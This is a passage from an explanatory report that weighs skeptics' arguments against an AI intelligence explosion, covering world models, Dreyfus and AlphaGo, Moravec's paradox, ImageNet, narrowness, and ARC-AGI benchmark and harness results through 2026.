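Models that work with images and video have done much worse. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), Meta's researchers made pairs of videos in which one shows something impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. People could almost always tell which was which, but most models did no better than guessing. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Saman Motamed and colleagues, 2025) showed video-generating models the start of a real event, such as a falling object, and had them generate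 the next five seconds. A score of 100 meant the generated video was as close to the real event as a second filming of it. The best model scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora made the videos that looked most realistic but scored only 10.

LeCun's approach has had some success here. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta trained a network called V-JEPA to predict the important features of missing parts of videos, as LeCun had proposed. They then measured its prediction errors on possible and impossible events. On an older and simpler version of the vanishing-object test, the impossible event produced the larger error 98 percent of the time. This supports his view that machines can learn intuitive physics by observation, though V-JEPA has far less general knowledge than a language model. All of these video results date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

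### Missing world models or gaps in training?

Even models that do well on such tests make mistakes that look absurd. In February 2026, a question spread online: you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 meters away, so should you walk or drive? The software company Opper asked 53 models, and only 11 gave the right answer, which is to drive. When Opper asked each model ten times, five were right every time. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026), say that AI greatly exceeds people at some tasks and is "hopeless at others any child can do." But Opper also asked 10,000 people the car wash question, and more than a quarter chose to walk.

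Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, thinks such errors all stem from language models' lack of world models, meaning internal representations of how things change over time. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he grants that developers have fixed many individual mistakes but argues that language models still lack these representations. In 2020, he and Davis tried 157 prompts on GPT-3. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports that it succeeded on 71, failed on 70 and gave flawed responses to 16.

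The blogger Scott Alexander expected larger models to correct such mistakes. In *My Bet*, he reran questions from Marcus's earlier tests that GPT-2 had failed. One was how many trophies are on a table if someone puts two there and then adds another. GPT-2's answer had been five, and a newer version of GPT-3 answered three. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he added that what we call a person's world model may be just a messy collection of habits that mostly work.

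Skeptics suspected that OpenAI was fixing GPT-3's embarrassing answers one at a time. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) discusses a set of questions by the economist Gary Smith, including whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. GPT-3 had said there was nothing to worry about. Alexander checked for this kind of fix by asking a similar new question each time, and the new answers had improved too. But Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, easily found new failures. He said he had somewhat favored failures when choosing which results to post, though GPT-3 also failed in most of his experiments.

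The best score on SimpleBench nearly doubled in less than a year and a half, even though most of its questions are private. That suggests models improved generally, because if developers were only patching known mistakes, scores would rise on published questions but not on new ones. A model that has improved in this way can still fail on the next strange question.

Researchers have also looked for world models more directly, with mixed results. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, its predicted moves changed to match the new position. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained another network on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map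 implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 percent.

A network can learn a partial world model, accurate where it has had a lot of practice and wrong elsewhere. More training can extend the accurate part without ever making it complete. This leaves a much weaker objection than the original, which claimed that machines could not acquire common sense at all. The remaining errors matter for an intelligence explosion mainly if they turn up in AI research. A system can design a better network without knowing how to get a car washed, but it has to notice when an experiment has gone wrong for a reason nobody thought to mention.

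## Are perception and intuitive judgment beyond machines?

Researchers often notice that an experiment has gone wrong, for instance because a curve on a graph looks odd, before they can work out why. Many skeptics thought that machines could do the reasoning that follows but couldn't notice the problem in the first place.

Choosing what to try next takes the same kind of judgment. A system that designs its successor by making 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million combinations to consider, and with 40 choices it has about a trillion. It can't test them all, so it must judge which ones are promising. If machines can't make that judgment, people must make it at every step, and an intelligence explosion can go no faster than they do.

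### Zeroing in and counting out

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, found a difference between how people and computers play chess in a transcript of a player thinking aloud. The player begins by noticing that an opposing rook is undefended, then works through what would happen if he pushed a pawn. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". Computers can count out, but the number of possible continuations in chess grows exponentially, so a program has to ignore most of them. Every rule that programmers had found for doing this either threw away some good moves or left too many to examine.

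Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, believed that players zero in on part of the board by following rules of thumb, perhaps unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why a player whose unconscious counting was fast and accurate would switch to slow, conscious counting as soon as he spotted the rook. He thought cues from the whole board, at the edge of the player's awareness, make some areas look promising or dangerous. He believed a digital computer couldn't do this, and that progress would require a completely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example. He expanded the argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

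The chess programs of the time were as bad as Dreyfus said. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but in 1960 the program he had helped write lost to a ten-year-old beginner. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions per second. Its win showed that chess doesn't require intuition, but left open whether a machine could have intuition.

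### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) gives the example that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining objects until the 2010s.

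Moravec argued that evolution had been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Our brains are so good at seeing that it feels easy. We are bad at reasoning, which is why it feels hard and why a machine needs much less to match us at it.

Skeptics could use this to argue that success at chess or algebra was no evidence that machines could manage the larger part of intelligence. But Moravec himself thought perception needed far more computation than researchers had, and he expected supercomputers to be powerful enough to match the brain by about 2010.

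### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The ImageNet contest was a difficult test of machine perception. Each program trained on about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, including more than 100 kinds of dog. It then made five guesses at the category of each new photograph. The "top-5 error" is the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

According to the organizers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the 2012 winner had an error rate of 16.4 percent and the runner-up 26.2 percent. No entrant except the winner improved on the previous year's best of 25.8 percent.

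*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes the winning design, which had about 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and calculates a weighted sum at each position. For example, a filter with weights −1, 0 and 1, applied to a row of pixels with brightnesses 10, 10, 10, 90 and 90, gives the sums 0, 80 and 80, so it responds where dark meets light. Because the same weights apply everywhere, a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere else in the image. Later layers combine edges into textures, and textures into parts such as ears and wheels.

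Training set the weights of these filters, so nobody had to choose them. This answered a complaint by the AI researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, which Dreyfus had quoted, that programs depended on people to tell them which features to look for. Dreyfus thought this problem could be partly solved, but he doubted that any program would recognize patterns as flexibly as people do.

Other teams adopted the method at once. The figures below come from the organizers and, for 2015 and 2017, from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

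| Year | Winning top-5 error |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

People often compare these numbers with a human error rate of 5.1 percent. That figure comes from one person, who practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500 more, choosing from a list of all 1,000 categories with sample pictures. A second person, who practiced on only 100 images, got 12 percent wrong. About a quarter of the first person's errors came from forgetting that a category existed, so the baseline partly measures how well someone has memorized the list. More than a third came from confusing similar animals or plants.

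*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94 percent, the first result below the human figure. But the human estimate was based on 1,500 images and has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, so this was a statistical tie. The paper warns that the result doesn't mean machines recognize objects better than people in general. The winning entry later in 2015 had a clearly lower error. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) rechecked the comparison with corrected labels that allow several right answers per image. The best models beat the best human labeler over all categories, though the human was still slightly better at recognizing objects, getting 99 percent right.

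The contest measures only whether a program can name something in a photograph. A program can win without locating the object, identifying what it is doing or predicting what will happen if someone bumps it. The 2014 winner also made mistakes that the human labeler didn't, such as missing a small ant on a stem or failing to recognize an object in a sketch. Still, critics had called ordinary visual recognition one of the things computers did worst, and within five years it had become too easy for a contest.

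### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go was a better test of Dreyfus's claim than chess, because counting out had failed in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. It is also hard to tell who is winning. A chess program can start by adding up the pieces, but in Go a stone's value depends on other stones, often far across the board. Professionals often explain a move by saying it felt right.

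In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed in 2014 that it would take about ten more years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

As Silver (2016) describes it, AlphaGo treats the board as a 19 × 19 image and uses convolutional networks like those that won the ImageNet contest. The policy network suggests moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players until it could predict the next move 57 percent of the time. A copy then improved by playing against other versions of itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from millions of positions in AlphaGo's games against itself, each labeled with the game's winner.

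A search program joins them together. It builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating these steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest value of Q + P/(1 + N), and keep doing so until reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet. Q is the average result of trying that move so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. (The full formula also includes a scaling factor.)
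2. Use the policy network to give each move in the new position a probability.
3. Estimate who is winning by averaging the value network's answer with the result of quickly playing the game out.
4. Update Q and N for every move that led there.

Suppose AlphaGo's search has tried move A five times, with P = 0.6 and Q = 0.1. Move A's total is 0.1 + 0.6/6 = 0.2. Move B has P = 0.3 and no tries yet, so its Q is 0 and its total is 0.3. The search therefore tries B next. In general, the search starts with moves that the policy network rates highly, but turns to others if the results are poor. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

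The policy network reduces the number of moves the search considers at each turn, and the value network reduces how far ahead the search has to look. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. The policy network does something close to zeroing in, and the search does the counting out. AlphaGo drew on both schools of AI that Dreyfus and Dreyfus had compared, using search to solve problems and neural networks to learn.

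In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open, who had seen the Fan Hui result, had given AlphaGo about a 65 percent chance of winning.

In the second game, AlphaGo played the most famous move of the match, move 37, placing a stone unusually far from the edge of the board. Commentators first took it for a mistake, and Fan Hui called it beautiful. Professionals described such moves as intuitive or creative because their value depended on the whole board and became clear only much later, so nobody could have justified them by calculation at the time. But AlphaGo's search selected move 37 even though its policy network, which imitated human instinct, had put the chance of a human playing it at only about 1 in 10,000.

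Lee won the fourth game with an equally unlikely move that AlphaGo failed to predict. People have since found strategies that reliably beat even stronger programs, so a program can play at a superhuman level and still have weaknesses.

Chess later provided a purer test of zeroing in. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) trained a network on ten million games, using a conventional chess program to score the positions. The network picks a move without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. Its training depended on a program that searches ahead, but the trained network plays from something like the intuition that Dreyfus thought a digital computer couldn't have.

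Dreyfus was right that expert judgment doesn't consist of rules anyone can write down, and that early AI programs lacked it, but he was wrong that a digital computer couldn't acquire it. Neural networks run on ordinary digital chips, so his objection fails even if they are the different sort of computer he had in mind. A defender could argue that they are, since they are loosely modeled on the brain, but that would save only his diagnosis.

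### Learning without human games

AlphaGo had learned much of its judgment from people, which left open whether machines could develop their own. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable, and that AI researchers had long wanted to do without it. They gave their new program only the rules of Go.

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs: a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. It starts with random weights and trains like this:

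1. The program plays itself, running a search of 1,600 steps before each move.
2. The search produces its own probabilities, π, based on how often it tried each move. They are usually better than p because the search has looked ahead.
3. When the game ends, the program records the result, z, as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty for large weights.

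The first part of the loss makes v a better forecast of the result. The second brings the network's initial move probabilities closer to those the search produced. The improved network then makes the search stronger, which gives the network a better target to train on. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

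The system improves itself in this loop, but only by improving its weights. It doesn't change the network's design or the training method, which DeepMind's researchers chose, so this isn't recursive self-improvement in the sense that matters for an intelligence explosion.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

The result restarted the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson. In October 2017, Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected accumulated human knowledge to matter more than the design of the learning system, but AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and its design was simpler than its predecessor's. A single laboratory built it, without components from a wider industry. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from much weaker than professionals to much stronger, without any system redesigning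 itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero wasn't a general intelligence.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. In his experience, most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, and the hard part is managing that complexity.

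Yudkowsky's inference about human knowledge holds for Go, where the rules let a program generate unlimited practice and score every game correctly. It doesn't extend to medicine or business, where nobody has a perfect simulator. The speed of training is also less striking than it sounds. The four specialized chips Yudkowsky mentioned were enough to play a match, but training took 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds per move. If games average 200 moves, one four-chip machine would have needed about 12 years, and finishing in three days would have taken the equivalent of about 1,500 machines.

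Hanson was right that success at one closed game says little about general intelligence. But his comparison with sorting understates the importance of a method that can learn good judgment where nobody knows how to write it down. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. Language models look like a better example than AlphaGo Zero, because one fairly simple design works for a wide range of tasks. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that much of the post applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, those models depended on a huge amount of human writing.

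### Robots and clocks

Moravec's observation still describes some of what AI does badly. ClockBench, a 2025 test, asked people and models to read pictures of analog clocks. People were right 89 percent of the time and the best model 13 percent. When a model read a clock correctly, it could usually do the arithmetic that followed. That same year, models solved five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. BabyVision, released in January 2026, uses puzzles that need little language or knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle. Adults scored 94 percent and Gemini 3 Pro about 50 percent, below the level of six-year-olds.

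Robots have similar trouble with housework. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robots on 50 household chores in a realistic simulation, and the winning team scored 26 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks. But in November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that training a robot on its own successes and failures had roughly halved its failure rate on some of the hardest tasks it tried, which included making espresso and folding laundry.

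Driving is an exception to Moravec's paradox. It depends on perception and movement in traffic, so the paradox suggests it should be among the last skills machines master. But a Waymo study of 56.7 million driverless miles found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. Waymo has an interest in the result, and its cars operate only in areas it has prepared for.

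Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites. He adds that vision was a standard example until deep learning solved much of it, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book, and that the same could happen to robotics.

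Moravec's paradox described the AI of 1988 well, but skeptics wrongly assumed it would always hold. If Narayanan is right, it can't support a claim that some skill is permanently beyond machines.

The remaining failures matter less for an intelligence explosion than for household robots. Most AI research consists of reading papers, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, which a computer can do without a robot body. A model that misreads clocks may also misread graphs, but it can usually get the underlying numbers. Robots would matter more for building chip factories and data centers. People could keep doing that physical work, but only at human speed.

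### Judgment about research

Narayanan instead distinguishes closed domains such as chess from open ones such as law and science. A program can play millions of chess games and learn immediately who won each one, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and get the same immediate feedback on which are good. He thinks the lack of such feedback may limit machine reasoning more than anything about how brains evolved.

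In AI research, models could get plenty of practice at judging small experiments but almost none at judging large ones. Suppose a developer wanted to give a model 4.9 million research results to learn from, as many as AlphaGo Zero had games. If each experiment took one hour on one chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips could run them all in about two days. If each were a training run the size of Chinchilla's, the same cluster would need more than 2,000 years, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip. Some results from small experiments carry over to large models, as Yang, Hu and colleagues found with training settings, but others don't.

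Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) tested one part of research judgment in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for the same task, and asked experts and language models which had performed better. Experts in language processing were right 49 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up related papers was right 64 percent of the time on the same kind of question and 77 percent on the full test. OpenAI's o3, without this training, did no better than chance.

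Like AlphaGo's policy network, the trained model had learned from past results to recognize promising options without being given a rule. Its accuracy was lower on unpublished ideas, about 64 percent, but a laboratory that could test only one idea from each pair would still benefit from using it. The experts' poor score also suggests that human intuition about experiments is easier to match than skeptics assumed. But people had already thought every published idea worth trying, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model can choose a good question.

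Chenglei Si and colleagues had earlier found that experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from other experts. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Reviewers then judged the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The model's ideas lost their lead because their scores fell much more than those of the human ideas, and the model proved worse than people at proposing ideas that worked.

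Both studies used models that are now well over a year old, and neither tested the longer-range judgment needed to pick a research direction and know when to abandon it. It may take years to find out whether such a decision was right, so models, like people, have few clear outcomes to learn from.

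## Is each AI system confined to one narrow task?

Until language models arrived, nearly every celebrated AI system did only one task. MYCIN could identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics, but it couldn't help with a broken leg. AlphaGo could judge a Go position better than any person, but it couldn't play checkers. Many skeptics expected AI systems to remain this narrow.

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves complained in their 2011 article that an excellent chess program can't use its skill in other games, and that a medical program full of facts about the body can't deduce that a tightrope walker has good balance. They called such systems brittle, but narrowness and brittleness are different faults. A narrow system can do only a few kinds of task, while a brittle one fails when a familiar task changes slightly. For example, a pocket calculator is extremely narrow but hardly ever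 fails, whereas GPT-3 responded to almost any request, but often incorrectly.

The argument from narrowness goes roughly like this:

1. Each success in AI has come from a system that people built for that task.
2. Skill at one task doesn't carry over to others, so a chess program can't drive.
3. AI research requires many different skills.
4. A growing collection of narrow systems will therefore never add up to one that can do AI research.

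Chalmers allowed that a system might start an intelligence explosion even if it could only design AI. But designing AI takes many skills. In one day a researcher might read a paper, write code, find out why a computing cluster crashed and persuade a colleague to drop a bad idea.

A general learning method can also produce narrow systems. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one learning algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess couldn't play Go.

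### One network, many tasks

A language model trains on recipes, court judgments and computer programs all at once, so a single network has to learn something about cooking, law and programming to predict them. The user then needs a way to tell it which task to do. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, that a few examples are often enough. Here is a simple prompt of this kind:

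```
plum → fruit
hammer → tool
trout → fish
violin →
```

A good model continues with "instrument". Now change the examples:

```
plum → prune
hammer → marteau
trout → truite
violin →
```

The last line is the same, but the model continues with "violon", the French word. The network's weights haven't changed. The examples work because they are part of the text the model uses to compute its prediction. Its training text was full of glossaries, quizzes and tables, and predicting the next entry in a table requires working out what the earlier entries have in common.

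GPT-3 was a mediocre generalist, but it was a single network doing work that had previously required dozens. It got 34 percent of three-digit additions right with only an instruction, 66 percent with one example and 80 percent with a longer list of examples. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, it averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per test. A version of BERT trained on each test's full set of examples got 69.0, though the best specialized systems reached 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

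Developers later trained models to follow plain instructions, so most tasks no longer needed the examples. They also connected the models to other software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The same model won a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after its training data ended.

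Using a computer is a broad skill because it makes up most office work. OSWorld, a test from 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary programs, such as updating a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of receipts. People completed about 72 percent of them, and the best model at the time completed 12 percent. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 72.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on a corrected version. Researchers have since produced a harder test, OSWorld 2.0. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called its own flagship model the best computer-use model in the world.

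These systems also do some AI research. The futurist Ramez Naam, who doubts that an explosion is near, describes a graph from Anthropic in which AI models collaborate on or lead more than 90 percent of the company's research tasks, though it shows none that a model completed autonomously. So the premise that each system can do only what people built it for is false, but it is harder to say how general the new systems are.

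### What an index of capability measures

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tries to measure general ability with a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 tests. Few models have taken all of them, so the index has to compare models that took different tests, as schools sometimes have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a test:

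expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all three from the scores, without using a model's release date or the computation that went into it. It fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

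Epoch's example uses two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual data, has a slope of 0.08, while the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21. When an AI system's score on the index rises from 130 to 150, its expected score rises from about 23 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from about 4 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. A sudden leap on one test may therefore reflect only that test's steep slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the index to detect a rapid acceleration in AI progress, such as one that AI systems might cause by automating AI research.

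One number can summarize a model's results on many tests because the scores tend to rise together. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of dozens of publicly available models on eight standard tests and found that a single number per model accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores.

This counts against the view that progress in one task has nothing to do with progress in another, but it doesn't prove that the models have a single general ability. A developer with more computing power and more data may improve many separate skills at once, even if none of those skills helps with the others.

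Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) tested whether one skill helps another by training models with and without computer code in their data. Adding code improved the models' scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8 percent in relative terms. This is direct evidence that skills carry over, although the effect is modest.

A correlation among models also doesn't show that they are equally good at everything, or that their strengths resemble ours. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds people to the comparison. Most people get nearly every ARC-AGI puzzle right but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't fit both results, because it would have to rank people above these models to match the puzzle scores and below them to match the science scores. The post therefore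 uses four scales instead of one.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, a software engineer who had argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible, had an answer to broad test scores before GPT-3 existed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

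intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new tasks it masters / (built-in knowledge + experience)

By this measure, a system that masters an unfamiliar game after an hour of practice is far more intelligent than one that masters it after a thousand years. A language model that passes exams in 50 subjects may just have practiced all of them an enormous amount. It would then be more like a large set of narrow intelligences in a single network than a general one.

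Chalmers's argument concerns only what systems can do, so Chollet's objection doesn't affect it where developers can give a system the necessary skills by training it on enough data. But research leads to problems that nobody has seen before, for which there is little data, and a system that learns slowly could get stuck on them.

Chollet designed a test of how well systems handle new problems, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. As *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains, each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids, usually two to five. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle, much easier than most, in which digits stand for colors and 0 is an empty square:

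```
Example 1        Example 2        Now solve

2 0 0   0 0 0    0 7 0   0 0 0    4 0 6   ? ? ?
0 0 3 → 0 0 0    0 7 0 → 0 7 0    0 0 1 → ? ? ?
0 0 0   2 0 3    0 0 0   0 7 0    0 0 0   ? ? ?
```

The colored squares fall to the bottom and stack up, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 0 0 6 and 4 0 1. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, so a model should gain little advantage from having read millions of books.

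### Three versions in seven years

For years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and as late as 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5 percent. Then OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7 percent in December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder set of puzzles in March 2025, and the models in eWeek's report on the launch scored between 0 and 1.3 percent on it.

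Scores on the new set also rose quickly. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 percent for a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on the first version and 90.4 percent on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Some of this progress was the kind Chollet had warned about. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the third version, says that even carefully made puzzle sets can become vulnerable once developers collect training data aimed at them. The organizers had noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colors behind the digits in a puzzle, although nothing in the prompt mentioned colors.

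The third version therefore replaced puzzles with simple games. The player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things out. The score depends on how many actions an AI system needs compared with people, a measure that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had proposed as the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and machines learn. People can solve every game, but ARC Prize (2026) put frontier AI at 0.26 percent when the test came out in March 2026.

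| Version | Released | Scores near launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024), 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 0–1.3% | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025), 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026), 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

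### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each screen of the game, sends the model's moves back and determines how much the model can remember.

OpenAI had examined the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized old material instead of losing it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

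In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the memory features and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, scores from different harnesses.

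Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites critics who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization. That criticism seems too harsh. Chollet told The Decoder (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*) that a harness made for the test is off limits, but general settings available to all of a company's customers are fair. People also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The 62.7 percent score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the 99.9 percent score better indicates what Astra can do in use.

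ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more trial and error than people, even on games they solved. It had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels. Astra wrote itself compact notes on the rules and the positions of objects. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze game with guards, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

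By the measure that Chollet's own organization chose, a language model now learns unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people. Chollet could still reply that the score counts only Astra's actions within each game, while his definition also counts everything it learned beforehand. Astra's training contained vastly more experience than any person has, and it may learn quickly only because of that training. This matters little for AI research, since the developer pays for the training once and can then run many copies.

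ARC Prize gives a better reason for caution, which is that its games have fixed rules and definite goals. It doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and is considering how its next test could measure recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

### Uneven ability

A broad system can still be much better at some tasks than others. Like Narayanan, Naam expects machines to do best where they get immediate feedback. He thinks AI is already superhuman at games and some formal mathematics, but he doesn't expect this to lead to superhuman judgment about everything else.

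A test of robot control from November 2026 shows how uneven a single model's abilities can be. The testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to direct a simulated humanoid robot, while separate software kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also played a toy piano perfectly and completed 61 of its 100 attempts overall. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put five dishes in the rack. Gripping objects was the main difficulty.

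As with ARC-AGI-3, the software around the model may be part of the problem. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. After researchers improved the controls without changing the model, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

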